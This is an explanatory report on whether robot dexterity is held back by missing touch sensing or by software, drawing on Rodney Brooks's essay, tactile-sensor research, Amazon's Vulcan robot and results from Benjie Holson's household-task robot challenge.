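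An AI trained on a robot without touch would be more like Stenger than Waterman, since it would have no habits that depended on touch. Constant attention might also be less of a burden for it. Robots also have an advantage over both patients, because sensors in a robot's joints measure where its limbs are even when its cameras can't see them. Working without touch would therefore probably be easier for a robot than these patients' experience suggests.

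But people without a sense of touch also have human brains, soft human fingertips and many years of practice, and they still struggle with their hands. *Loss of haptic feedback impairs control of hand posture* (Miall, Rosenthal et al., 2019) describes tests on three people with permanent sensory loss throughout their arms, all of whom reported difficulty with everyday manual tasks. The evidence will always be limited because such people are so rare. Cole told Radiolab (2010) that he knew of about six in the world with a loss like Waterman's.

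### Brooks's argument about touch

Brooks published his essay in September 2025, when humanoid robots were attracting billions of dollars of investment. Tesla and Figure, two companies that build them, had said they would teach their robots manual skills from video of people at work. Brooks thinks they hope to repeat the success of end-to-end learning, in which a neural network learns from examples to turn an input directly into the desired output. This approach had already transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language processing.

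Brooks argues that engineers in all three fields first had to put the signal into a suitable form:

1. In speech recognition, software typically cuts the sound into overlapping frames of about 25 milliseconds and splits it into frequency bands. Much of this processing came from telephone engineers, who had worked out which parts of the signal a listener needs.
2. In image labelling, software arranges the camera's stream of numbers into a grid. The first layers of the network then look for the same patterns everywhere in it, so a cat in one corner looks the same as a cat in the middle. Researchers modelled these layers on the visual systems of cats and monkeys.
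3. Language models start with writing, which people invented to send words to readers in other places and times. Software breaks the text into common fragments, about 50,000 different ones for English, and represents each as a long list of numbers.

People have long had ways to record sounds, images and words, but they have no comparable way to record what a hand feels, send it to someone else and play it back. Brooks uses the match test and decades of research on skin and muscle to argue that human dexterity depends heavily on touch. A video shows where someone's fingers went but not what they felt, so he thinks no amount of video will be enough to teach a robot dexterity. He expects the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

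He also thinks researchers are trying to teach the wrong thing. They usually train a robot to go directly from its current sensor readings to its next movement, but people often seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. The woman in the video, for example, straightened the matches before trying again, which made the next step easier even though it brought her no closer to a flame.

Brooks has a stake in this dispute because his company makes wheeled warehouse robots. He writes that potential investors have asked why it bothers when humanoids will soon take over most human jobs. His argument is narrower than his title suggests. When a reader proposed other sensors, such as infrared and ultrasound, he replied that he was ruling out only learning from ordinary cameras.

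The essay combines two problems that have different implications for human-level AI. The first is that robots have no touch data to learn from. A sufficiently capable AI might solve this by learning from far fewer examples, or by practising on a robot with touch sensors and collecting its own data. The second is that many robots can't feel what they are doing while they work. Intelligence alone can't add the missing sensors, so the AI would have to manage without touch, as the woman with the match did.

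### Replies to Brooks

The roboticist Chris Paxton, in *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?*, agrees that touch is useful but says that "everyone knows this". Figure's newest robot at the time had touch sensors in its hands. 1X's NEO didn't appear to have any, but it could measure the forces in its tendons. Paxton adds that cameras near the hands can provide some of the same information, since they can show objects deforming, and that they can also show the inside of a cabinet when cameras in the robot's head can't. These points are a good reply to the charge that companies are ignoring touch, but they do little to support the claim that existing hardware is sufficient, because companies that add sensors are changing the hardware.

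Paxton also concedes that touch data is hard to collect by teleoperation. The robot can record what its sensors detect, but the operator usually can't feel the contact and so can't demonstrate how to respond to it. He suggests that reinforcement learning, in which a robot improves by trial and error, could avoid this problem because it needs no human demonstrator. Brooks praises an MIT device that attaches a robot hand to a person's glove. The person moves the robot's fingers with their own and feels some of the forces on its joints, while sensors on the robot hand record the contact.

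Image labelling is the weakest of Brooks's three examples. By his own account, the new methods succeeded partly because researchers stopped programming computers to find edges, shapes and shading. Engineers still supplied a grid of almost raw pixels and a network that treats every part of the grid alike. They could arrange the readings from a patch of touch sensors in much the same way, without first understanding how touch works. The shortage of touch recordings is harder to dismiss, because people had taken enormous numbers of photographs before anyone wanted to train a network on them, and no similar archive of touch exists.

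One of Brooks's readers used a different comparison with language to suggest that enough video might make up for missing touch. Sceptics had long said that a machine couldn't master language from text alone, because words refer to things it has never seen or felt, but language models became quite proficient without that experience. The same reader doubted that anyone could afford enough video, since language models had the whole internet to learn from. The comparison also concerns only how a robot learns. Even if video taught a robot how hard people usually squeeze a glass, the robot would still have to notice when a particular glass began to slip.

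### What the match test can support

Another reader, a robotics researcher who signed his comment "Oliver", was more impressed by how quickly the woman adapted. After relying on her fingertips all her life, she found a way to manage without them in about 20 seconds. He was sure that with more attempts she would do about as well numb as she had before. His own group has built robot hands from flexible materials that can manipulate objects for long periods with no sensing. He still expects sensing to matter for dexterity in the end, but doesn't think the videos prove it.

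The test supports the view that hardware is the problem, because it is evidence that the same brain and muscles do much worse, at least initially, when the fingertips can't feel. An AI with that woman's skill probably couldn't match her normal speed at first on a robot without tactile sensors. But she still lit the match, so the test doesn't show that the task requires feeling in the fingertips.

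Her success supports the view that software is the problem, because it shows that a good enough controller can do at least one fiddly task with sight and the feeling in the rest of the hand. However, her fingertips were still soft enough to mould around a matchstick, which a hard gripper can't do. The video ends when she succeeds, so it doesn't show whether practice would get her back to seven seconds. Johansson and Westling's numb subjects suggest that recovery might be only partial. They soon stopped letting things slip, but one of them, averaged over 32 lifts, was still gripping much too hard and taking longer to start. That is too few lifts to rule out further improvement.

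Being slow might matter less for a robot than for a person. A week has 168 hours, so a robot working at a quarter of human speed could do about as much as someone with a 40-hour job if it never stopped for charging or repairs. That would suit a job like sorting parts overnight, but not one on an assembly line where a slow robot holds up everyone else.

Extra time helps less when there is nothing to see. A reader had suggested to Brooks that Stenger, a law clerk, proves people can manage without touch. Brooks answered that her independence is remarkable, but her dexterity is very different from other people's and far from what factory work or nursing requires. His example of the difference was reaching into the inside pocket of a bag, recognising several objects by feel and pulling out the right one. Paxton's cameras near the hand might help in a cabinet, but a pocket has little room or light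 for a camera.

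## Robots fitted with touch sensors

A robot needs a sense of touch to find something in a dark pocket. Companies already sell many of the touch sensors that engineers have invented, so these count as existing hardware even though they are still rare on working robots.

### How the sensors work

The most detailed sensors contain a small camera. In GelSight, a design from MIT, the camera faces the back of a soft, clear gel pad with a reflective coating on its outer surface. Lights of different colours shine on the coating from different sides. Where an object dents the pad, each slope reflects more of one colour than the others, so software can calculate the slope at every point and map the dent from the results. Dots on the pad shift sideways when an object drags on it, which warns of a slip. Digit 360, a rounded fingertip that Meta announced in 2024, also has a camera inside and can pick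 out details of about 7 micrometres. A person can't tell two points from one unless they are at least about a millimetre apart, though people can feel much finer textures by moving a finger across them.

Other sensors give up detail to be thinner or cheaper. A magnetic skin is a layer of rubber full of magnetic particles, and a chip underneath measures how the magnetic field changes when something presses on the rubber. A resistive skin contains a material whose electrical resistance changes under pressure. A capacitive skin has two conducting layers separated by a springy material. Its capacitance is roughly inversely proportional to the gap between the layers, so a press that narrows the gap by 10% raises the capacitance by about 11%.

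A force sensor at the wrist measures the slight bending of a piece of metal and uses it to calculate the force along three axes and the torque about each. The sensor is away from the wear at the fingertips, but it measures only the total force and torque on the hand. If two fingers squeeze a glass from opposite sides, their forces cancel, and the sensor gives the same reading for a gentle grip as for a crushing one.

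| Sensor | Finest detail | Typical speed | Typical cost | Wear and other limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human fingertip | About 1 mm | Feels vibrations up to about 400 a second | – | Heals itself |
| Camera behind gel | Under 0.1 mm | Tens of images a second | Hundreds of dollars | Gel scratches and tears; bulky |
| Magnetic skin | About 1 mm | Hundreds of readings a second | A few dollars for the skin | Nearby magnets and steel disturb it |
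| Resistive or capacitive skin | A millimetre or more | Hundreds of readings a second | Varies widely | Readings drift; many wires |
| Wrist force sensor | None | Up to thousands of readings a second | Often thousands of dollars | Can't locate the contact |

Robot touch sensors fall further short of human skin in coverage than in detail. Skin covers the whole hand, while most artificial sensors cover one fingertip or pad. The F-TAC Hand, presented in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, has 17 camera-based sensors in its fingers and palm. They cover about 70% of the gripping side of the hand and have a resolution of 0.1 mm. In 600 trials, the hand did significantly better at complicated grasps with touch than without it, because the controller could detect where an object had ended up and adjust the grasp. These trials don't show how long the sensors' gel would last in a factory.

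### Amazon's Vulcan

Amazon already uses robots with touch sensors in its warehouses. It stores goods in fabric shelving units with compartments about a foot square, which hold up to ten items on average behind elastic bands. Aaron Parness, a director of applied science at Amazon, called the typical robot "numb and dumb" in the company's 2025 announcement of Vulcan, its first robot with a sense of touch. He said that when industrial robots hit something unexpectedly, they have tended to make an emergency stop or smash through it.

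Vulcan's sense of touch is crude compared with skin. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that puts items onto the shelves. It holds the new item between two paddles and slides an aluminium plank into the compartment to push the other items aside. A force sensor at the base of the plank measures how hard it is pushing. A second sits behind the hook that opens the elastic bands, and a simpler one measures the grip of the paddles. After pushing, the robot compares the gap with the width of the new item. If the item will fit, conveyor belts on the paddles feed it in. Otherwise the robot sends it back to a buffer to try again later.

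Touch also helps correct estimates of the available space made from camera images. Estimates from images alone were 36 mm too low on average, partly because an image doesn't show how far soft goods will squash. After the robot had pushed on the contents of a compartment, its later estimates were almost exactly right on average. Individual estimates still varied nearly as much as before, with a standard deviation of 34 mm instead of 40 mm.

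Hudson and colleagues analysed 100,000 attempts. The robot succeeded in 86% of them, and in another 9% it failed harmlessly, with the item still in its paddles. It dropped something in 3.8% of attempts and damaged something in 0.24%. It succeeded 91% of the time when it could put the item straight into free space, but only 67% of the time when it first had to sweep other things aside. In March 2025 the robots stowed 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people working on the same floor.

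According to Automated Warehouse (2025), Parness told a robotics conference that touch makes the robot faster because it can move quickly and respond on contact instead of "watching and watching and watching". Robots without touch do often move slowly to be safe. But Hudson and colleagues acknowledge that people are still quicker at handling the contents of a compartment. The robot nearly keeps up because separate machines open the bands and fetch the next item at the same time. Amazon designed all this equipment around one job, so Vulcan is weak evidence that a general-purpose arm with a few added sensors could do as well.

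Vulcan also relies on a worker, who checks the incoming items, keeps back any that the robot can't take, such as liquids, and feeds three robots. Amazon says Vulcan can handle about 75% of the types of item it stores. A different version takes items off the shelves with a camera and a suction cup. *Vulcan Pick* reports that this robot handled more than 12,000 customer orders in six months with a success rate of over 90%. That rate seems to cover only the picks it attempted. According to the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026), the robot received 6,561 requests between January and March 2025, attempted 5,157 and completed 4,690. It succeeded in 91% of its attempts but fulfilled only 71% of the requests. About 19% of requests went to a person because the robot couldn't deal with the bands or plan a reliable pick. A mobile robot then had to carry the whole shelving unit to another workstation,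 which can add to congestion.

Some of the stowing failures look like software problems. In the 100,000 attempts, the paddles always squeezed with a force of 80 N, which crushed some light boxes, although Amazon's announcement describes paddles that adjust their grip to each item. Hudson and colleagues expect a gentler grip to prevent most of this damage. In a separate test on the same hardware, a learned model that chose which item to put where raised the stowing rate from 308 to 326 items an hour.

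Other failures show the limits of measuring force alone. In one, a soft toy in a plastic bag caught on the edge of a compartment, bent downwards and fell out. The toy was so soft that the force sensors barely detected the problem, though a camera could have shown it.

Vulcan has been working in Spokane and Hamburg since 2025. Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026) reports that Amazon doesn't plan to use it more widely until 2027.

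### The same controller with and without touch

Vulcan differs from other robots in too many ways to show how much touch contributes. A better test is to train the same controller twice, once with cameras alone and once with cameras and tactile readings, and give both versions the same task. *Which Physical Tactile Cues Matter for Contact-Rich Imitation Learning?* (2026) does this for three tasks, with 30 trials of each. *FELT* (2026), which is mainly about generating artificial touch signals from camera images, includes a comparison on four tasks, with 20 trials of each.

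| Task | Trials per controller | Cameras only | Cameras and touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorienting a tube | 30 | 47% | 77% |
| Wiping a blackboard | 30 | 60% | 83% |
| Putting a peg in a hole | 30 | 67% | 77% |
| Inserting a tube | 20 | 40% | 55% |
| Nesting cups | 20 | 25% | 35% |
| Wiping with an eraser | 20 | 65% | 90% |
| Inserting a triangular peg | 20 | 50% | 70% |

Robots did better with touch in every row, but some differences are tiny. Touch added two successes in 20 trials with the cups and three in 30 with the peg in a hole, which could easily be chance. The totals are more convincing, with successes rising from 52 to 71 out of 90 in the larger comparison and from 36 to 50 out of 80 in the smaller one.

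The biggest gains came in wiping and in reorienting a tube. Wiping requires steady pressure, which is hard to judge from a picture of an eraser against a board, and the gripper's fingers can hide a tube as it slips or turns. Results for insertion were more mixed, perhaps because a camera can often show that a peg has missed or jammed. *Robotics Levels of Autonomy* (Knuhtsen, Patel and colleagues, 2025) puts finding a phone in a pocket and driving a screw onto its thread in the highest of its five levels of robot ability, which it describes as still in research.

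There is less evidence about fragile objects because no task in the table mainly tests whether the robot crushes something. *SimpleTouch* (2026), which proposes a way to feed touch readings to a vision-language-action model, reports a gain of 20 percentage points for wiping a board but only 10 for picking up chips.

All these results measure how much touch helps today's controllers, and some of that benefit may come from compensating for the controllers' weaknesses. Paxton notes in *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?* that vision-language-action models are bad at tasks that need even a short memory. They work best when the current sensor readings contain everything relevant to the next movement. If a cup tilted a moment ago, a controller with no memory can respond only if a sensor still registers the problem, whereas a person would remember seeing it tilt. A human-level AI with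 a better memory might therefore lose less without touch.

### Using a camera instead

Many robots have a camera on the wrist, close to the fingers. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the roboticist Benjie Holson explains how this camera can partly replace touch. When a gripper closes, its rubber fingers bend and the object gives a little, and the controller can learn from demonstrations how these changes relate to force. When a robot spreads peanut butter, for example, the camera shows the knife bending and the bread squashing. Physical Intelligence's robots did this task with cameras alone, though Holson had thought it would require force sensing.

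In the simplest case, a rubber finger behaves like a spring. A force F bends it by a distance x = F/k, where k is its stiffness, so the smallest force the camera can detect is k times the smallest movement it can detect. If k is 1 newton per millimetre and the smallest detectable movement is 0.2 mm, the smallest detectable force is 0.2 N. If the finger is ten times as stiff, the force has to reach 2 N to be detected, which is about half the weight of a 400 g glass of water. GelSight relies on the same principle, but its camera is inside the finger, where nothing can block the view or change the lighting.

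A wrist camera doesn't help when nothing visible moves. A hard gripper barely bends when it holds a metal key, and the first small slips happen underneath the fingertip, hidden from the camera. A camera that takes 30 images a second also can't follow vibrations faster than 15 cycles a second, and most of the vibrations people feel through a tool are faster than that. Inside a closed bag, the camera may show only cloth.

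*Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026) compares touch sensors with a wrist camera on a robot that kept its other cameras in both cases. The robot retrieved an object from an opaque bag in 82% of trials with touch and 50% with the wrist camera. It wiped a whiteboard in 72% of trials with touch and 47% with the wrist camera. It inserted a plug in 47% of trials with touch and 33% with the wrist camera, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. The 50% success rate in the bag is surprisingly high for a robot with no touch sensors and no proper view inside the bag. It may have learned a way of reaching that often worked without sensing the object.

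The whiteboard trials also tested the robot with both sensors and with neither:

| | Without touch | With touch |
|---|---|---|
| **Without a wrist camera** | 13 of 60 | 43 of 60 |
| **With a wrist camera** | 28 of 60 | 39 of 60 |

With a wrist camera but no touch sensors, the robot failed mostly while trying to pick up the eraser. It picked up the eraser 31 times and finished wiping in 28 of those. With both the camera and touch sensors, it picked up the eraser 42 times and finished wiping in 39. The camera therefore replaced touch well during the wiping but less well during the pickup.

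A robot might also benefit from touch during training and then work without it. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) tests this in simulation. Its controller learns using touch but then relies on cameras, and it averaged 78% success across four tasks. When the camera conditions changed, the average fell to 59%, and success at inserting a tube fell from 92% to 58%. Changes in lighting made little difference. A controller that infers contact from images can evidently go wrong when its view changes, which would not affect a touch sensor in the fingertip.

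### Whether sensors, data or methods are in short supply

Methods seem to matter a great deal. With the same 50 demonstrations of each task, *SimpleTouch* averaged 77.5% across six tasks. The strongest comparable method, which also used touch and had no earlier training on tactile data, averaged 45.2%. The other controllers with touch still misread contact or made corrections that didn't help. In the peg-in-hole test, the robot succeeded 20 times out of 30 with or without raw images from the tactile sensor.

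*Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) trained a controller to predict what its tactile sensors would register next as well as how to move. The controller averaged 70% across five tasks, compared with 42% without the prediction and 26% without touch. Touch therefore added 16 percentage points for the simpler controller and 44 for the better one. This single experiment suggests that smarter controllers may gain more from touch, which counts against the idea that better software will make the sensors unnecessary. It also suggests that robots with tactile sensors could do much more than they do now without changes to their bodies.

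Tactile data is also scarce, partly because teleoperation yields so little of it. DEXOP, the glove-mounted robot hand from MIT that Brooks praised, uses a mechanical linkage instead of motors to move its fingers with the wearer's. Its developers found that people could demonstrate tasks faster and more accurately with it than by teleoperation, and that controllers learned more from each hour of recording. But recordings of human touch alone may not be enough. In the five-task experiment, adding more human demonstrations to a fixed number of robot ones improved results on the three tasks tested, but a controller trained only on human demonstrations never succeeded.

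A human-level AI could work on better methods directly, since that research is largely done on a computer. But it couldn't stop a soft fingertip from wearing out. ReSkin, a magnetic skin from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, lasts for more than 50,000 contacts, according to its developers. Amazon wanted its stowing robot, Vulcan, to work more than 20 hours a day. At 224 items an hour and one contact per item, a ReSkin fingertip on that robot would reach 50,000 contacts in about 11 days. Vulcan largely avoids this problem because its force sensors sit behind the parts that touch the goods, but this placement prevents it from feeling fine detail.

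Replacing a cheap skin every couple of weeks might be affordable if the robot can tell when the skin has failed. In *FELT*, a controller trained with touch succeeded in 29 of 80 trials when its tactile readings were all set to zero, compared with 36 for a controller trained without touch. A more capable AI would probably notice the dead sensor and fall back on its cameras, but it would have to work without touch until someone replaced the skin.

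## A household-task challenge and the robots that attempted it

In September 2025, Benjie Holson published a list of 15 household tasks that he thought would force robot builders to develop new abilities, and he offered a medal to the first robot to do each one. Holson works at Robust AI, the warehouse-robot company Brooks co-founded. He is the roboticist who explained how a wrist camera can partly replace touch, though he had once expected much less of cameras.

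In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, Holson wrote that the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing had disappointed him because people really want robots to do their chores. Robots could already fold laundry by learning from demonstration, in which an operator repeats a task of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times by teleoperation and a neural network learns to copy the recordings. Holson thought that robots trained this way generally lacked force feedback at the wrist, fine control of the fingers, a sense of touch, and precision better than about 1 to 3 cm. Folding a towel needs none of these, because the cloth is light, a pinch holds it, a camera can see the grasp, and an error of a centimetre does no harm.

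He picked tasks that seemed to need at least one of them. Cleaning a window with a spray bottle takes a finger strong enough to pull the trigger. Spreading peanut butter takes a firm grip on the knife and the right amount of pressure. In the unlocking task, someone drops a keyring into the robot's hand, and the robot has to work the right key into position and turn it in a lock without putting the keys down.

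A robot had to do the task on its own, in an uncut video at normal speed, and could take up to ten times as long as Holson did. It also had to be a general-purpose machine, which ruled out industrial orange peelers. One successful video was enough to win a medal, so a medal showed that a robot could do a task but not how often it would succeed.

Holson told Scientific American that he had expected the first bronze medals to be won within a month or two, most of the others over the following six months, and the hardest after a year or a year and a half. But in his original post, he estimated that hanging up a dress shirt was 3 to 10 years away.

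### Three months of results

IHMC Robotics won the first medal in October 2025, when its robot went through a door with a round knob in 18 seconds. Sunday Robotics won another for rolling up matched socks. On 22 December, Physical Intelligence published videos of its robots doing most of the remaining tasks. The table shows which tasks each company had done when Holson announced a second round.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
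|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Round-knob push door (IHMC Robotics) | Self-closing push door (nobody) | Self-closing pull door (Physical Intelligence) |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt (Physical Intelligence) | Turn a sock inside out (Physical Intelligence) | Hang up a dress shirt (nobody) |
| Tools | Clean a window (Physical Intelligence) | Make a peanut butter sandwich (Physical Intelligence) | Use a key (Physical Intelligence, in an easier version) |
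| Fingertips | Roll matched socks (Sunday Robotics) | Use a dog-poop bag (Physical Intelligence) | Peel an orange by hand (nobody) |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter (Physical Intelligence) | Wash peanut butter off the gripper (Physical Intelligence) | Wash a greasy pan (Physical Intelligence) |

Scientific American credits Physical Intelligence with 11 of the 15 tasks. That total seems to include peeling an orange, which the company's robot did with a tool and the company doesn't count as a success. The robot also picked up the key from a table instead of catching it in its gripper, and Holson kept a medal available for the original version of that task.

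Even so, the results came more than a year sooner than he had expected. Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* quotes his account of what he got wrong. He had thought that spreading peanut butter and wiping glass needed force feedback, that handling keys and socks needed hands with many fingers, and that cleaning a gripper needed a robot built to get wet. The robots did all of this with cameras and two-jaw grippers. His own experience might have made him doubt that many fingers were necessary. In 2008 he worked on a robot with a 22-degree-of-freedom hand on one arm and a large two-finger gripper on the other, and he used the gripper for most tasks when he teleoperated it.

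Some other companies still use touch sensors. At about the same time, Figure demonstrated Helix 02, a controller for its humanoid robots, in a four-minute task made up of 61 actions. The robot had palm cameras and tactile sensors.

### How the robots learned the tasks

Physical Intelligence used π0.6, a vision-language-action model. Such a model starts as a vision-language model, which learns from text and images, mostly from the web, and can describe a picture or answer questions about it. Developers then train it on robot recordings that pair camera and joint-sensor readings with the robot's next movements.

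Let *o* stand for the recent camera images and joint positions, *c* for the instruction, and *a* for the next stretch of movement in the recording. Training adjusts the network to raise the average of log *p*(*a* | *o*, *c*), where *p* is the probability the model gives to the demonstrator's recorded movement. Models like Physical Intelligence's never calculate this probability, so their training optimises an approximation of the average.

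*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's successor, which combines a vision-language model of about 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) with a smaller network of 860 million that produces the movements. The smaller network starts with random numbers and refines them in five steps into a plan of 50 small movements, which lasts one second on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of these movements before it switches to a newer plan. Starting from random numbers lets the model choose among several good movements instead of blending them. For example, if half the demonstrators reached around a cup on the left and half on the right, a model that learned the average would knock the cup over.

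π0.6 had already learned from many robots doing many tasks before Physical Intelligence turned to Holson's list. For each chore, the company then fine-tuned it, which means that it continued the training on examples of that chore alone. Most chores took less than nine hours of examples, and the sock took about eight. If each example lasted a minute, nine hours would hold 540 of them. According to Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), collecting these examples was most of the work.

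### General knowledge without robot experience

To find out how much the earlier robot training mattered, Physical Intelligence also fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model that had never had it.

| Starting point | Average success | Average progress through the task |
|---|---|---|
| π0.6, already trained on robots | 52% | 72% |
| Ordinary vision-language model | 0% | 9% |

The ordinary model could presumably recognise a key and a lock, and it had seen hours of examples of the task, but that wasn't enough. This is evidence against the idea that a model with general knowledge needs little extra training to acquire motor skills. Physical Intelligence argues that text from the web contains little about physical skills, since nobody posts instructions for moving an arm to scrub a greasy pan. On this view, Moravec's paradox is largely due to a shortage of data and should fade as robots record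 more of their work. The company has spent years collecting such data, so it has an interest in this explanation, but the comparison supports it.

How far the result applies to human-level AI is less clear. The vision-language model inside π0.7 is far smaller than the models that write software, and if the one in the comparison was similar, its general knowledge was limited. The model in the comparison also learned only by copying. A person who fumbles a key works out why and tries something else, and a human-level AI might do the same, so it might need far fewer examples. It could also start with robot experience, because the recordings that trained π0.6 already exist and a developer with access to them could train a much more capable model on them. Researchers have also tried giving general-purpose models direct control of a robot, which tests the question better than a small model can.

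### What the gripper couldn't do

Physical Intelligence failed to win two of the five gold medals and blames the robot's hardware for both failures. The shirt in the laundry event starts with one sleeve inside out, and the gripper was too wide to fit into the sleeve. The company said it should fix this in its next version of the hardware. Holson had estimated that the task was 3 to 10 years away, partly because it is difficult to make a strong, dexterous hand small enough for a sleeve. His other reason was the buttons, which the robot never got far enough to try.

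The gripper couldn't peel an orange either, so the company let the robot use a metal tool. The software could do the task with the tool, but it still had to keep track of which parts it had peeled and press hard enough to lift the skin without damaging the fruit.

In April 2026 a Chinese company, Xingdong Era (also known as Robotera), said its robot had peeled an orange using only its hands. GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) reports that it was 35% faster than Physical Intelligence's robot had been with a tool. The company also claimed to be 25% faster with the key and 30% faster with the sock, for which it used about a third less data. Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* says all three tasks require millimetre accuracy, much finer than the 1 to 3 cm Holson had thought typical. These are the company's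 own claims. If they are right, existing robot hands can peel an orange without a tool, even though Physical Intelligence's gripper could not, and an AI controlling Physical Intelligence's robot would have needed only a different hand.

### Holson's new forecast

Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away, and he now says at least six. He told Scientific American that he had expected robots to take much longer to do anything useful in a home, even in a demonstration. His new minimum is close to Levine's median estimate of five years for robots that can run a household, although Levine co-founded the company whose results surprised Holson.

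Holson still worries about reliability and safety. Waymo's cars were driving on public roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride in one until 2024. He also suspects that Physical Intelligence's robots might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. Each step towards working in more settings seems to take about ten times as much data, so a few days of collecting examples become weeks or months.

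The average success rate of 52% supports the first worry. If each attempt were independent, a robot that succeeded at each chore 52% of the time would get through three in a row only 14% of the time. If a success counts as 100% progress, the overall progress figure of 72% means that failed attempts got about 42% of the way through on average, which suggests that they weren't all near misses. A robot that stops halfway through using a dog-poop bag leaves its owner worse off than before, while one that leaves a greasy pan in the sink does little harm.

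Physical Intelligence didn't try very hard to raise these rates. A month earlier it had released π\*0.6, a version that improves through reinforcement learning. The company didn't use reinforcement learning in the Olympics work, so 52% is probably well below what the same robots could have achieved.

### More reliable robots and unfamiliar tasks

π0.7, which Physical Intelligence released in April 2026, no longer needed separate training for each chore. The same model made peanut butter sandwiches, turned shirts inside out and drove through doors, and Ai and colleagues found that it nearly matched versions of π0.6 that had specialised in each task. It also made espresso, built boxes and folded laundry about as well as models that had practised those tasks by reinforcement learning.

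One reason is that it could learn from bad examples. Ai and colleagues labelled each recording with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot runs, they ask the model for a fast attempt with a quality of 5 and no mistakes. A model trained without the labels could get worse at folding laundry when they added slower and clumsier recordings, because it copied those too. A model trained with the labels kept improving as the data grew. This makes practice more valuable, since the company can use every failed attempt by a robot for training.

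Ai and colleagues report that success rates are often above 90% for tasks the model has trained on, but between 60% and 80% for new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. They say they can't be sure which tasks are truly new, because their collection of recordings is so large that it may contain similar tasks.

Their most useful test for the software argument compared the model with people at folding shirts using a pair of UR5e arms. These industrial arms are longer, heavier and harder to teleoperate than the ones in the model's laundry recordings. The ten human operators had an average of 375 hours of practice on various robots, but none had folded a shirt with these arms before.

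| | Success | Progress through the task |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced operators | 80.6% | 90.9% |
| π0.7 | 80% | 85.6% |

π0.7 also changed its method to suit the larger arms. The operators who recorded the laundry examples had often tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, but the model gripped the cloth from straight above. So for this task, with this robot, existing software roughly matched a human operator. However, the operators in the comparison were on their first attempts, and the students who tried Mobile ALOHA got much faster within five, so a fairer comparison would let both the operators and the model practise.

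The robot still needed help with longer tasks. It would have failed if told simply to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, because the job has too many stages, so a person had to talk it through them with instructions such as "open the air fryer". Ai and colleagues then used those instructions to train a second model to replace the person, and the robot did about as well. Nobody had to teleoperate the robot to teach it the task. A human-level AI could probably give such instructions itself, and some robotics companies intend to divide the work this way, with general-purpose AI doing the planning.

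Reports from paying customers are more mixed. In February 2026 Physical Intelligence published a partner's account of robots using π0.6 to pack real orders in warehouses, with people stepping in whenever the model had trouble. In October the company opened its newest models to outside developers. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a wheel loader in Utah that fills dump trucks with nobody in the cab, and a two-armed robot that learned in four days to smooth the edges of parts used in its own assembly. The developers still have to collect demonstrations, train the model, watch it fail and decide what to demonstrate next. The company writes that construction, surgery and warehouse work would each take "an entire company" to tackle. Still, Dina (2026), in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, reports that investors may value Physical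 Intelligence at about $20 billion.

Its rival Generalist makes the strongest claim about reliability. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) reports the company's statement that its GEN-1 model has reached "production-level success rates" on a broad range of physical skills. A robot that packs 500 boxes a day with 99% reliability still gets five wrong, but a warehouse could tolerate that more easily than a robot that fails half the time.

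Results from a shared test are much worse. *PhAIL*, a leaderboard for robot controllers, runs competing models on the same arm. *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026) reports its April 2026 results for four open-source models. The best one moved objects at 5% of the human rate and needed a person's help about every four minutes. Taking twenty times as long as a person would exceed even Holson's generous time limit. Companies' best models are probably better than the ones they release openly, but the companies chose the tasks and conditions used to measure their reliability.

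### The second round

Holson announced 15 harder tasks in 2026. He wrote that robots now seemed to have "the dexterity of a three year old with the patience of a computer".

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs | Catch a thrown egg | Fry an egg and slide it onto a plate | Separate the yolk using the shell |
| Tools | Clean up spilled ketchup | Hammer in a nail | Wind and throw a yo-yo |
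| Bedroom | Make a bed | Put on a fitted sheet | Put on a duvet cover |
| Fingertips | Open a granola bar | Turn to page 67 of a paperback while holding it | Sort a hand of five playing cards |
| Whole body | Carry a coffee table through a door with a person | Take out the rubbish | Get into a car and buckle up |

In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, Holson kept the tenfold time allowance, which gives a robot 46 minutes to put on a duvet cover. Extra time can make up for poor dexterity in chores like this, and an owner who is out at work may not care how long the robot takes.

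Moving slowly does not help with the egg, the nail or the yo-yo. A hammer moving at a tenth of the speed strikes with a hundredth of the energy, which may not move the nail. An egg that rises 30 cm and falls back to the same height is in the air for about half a second. π0.7 goes up to half a second between plans, so the egg could land before the robot had reacted to seeing it move. That delay is a limit of the controller, but the arms can also be too slow, as Yao and colleagues found when they had to switch to a different arm model to catch a soft ball.

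Other tasks require strength. Holson says making a bed takes a surprising amount, a fitted sheet takes more, and hammering requires a very strong grip. An AI can't increase the force a motor produces, although it can brace an arm or use both grippers. The cards, the paperback and the yo-yo seem to require fingers, because the robot has to hold an object and rearrange it at the same time. But Holson had said much the same about the key and the sock, and he admits he is less confident in his guesses than before.

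π0.7 has made a start on one of these tasks. It can replace the bag in a rubbish bin, but Holson's version continues through a door, down two or three steps or a ramp, and out to the kerb with the wheeled bin.

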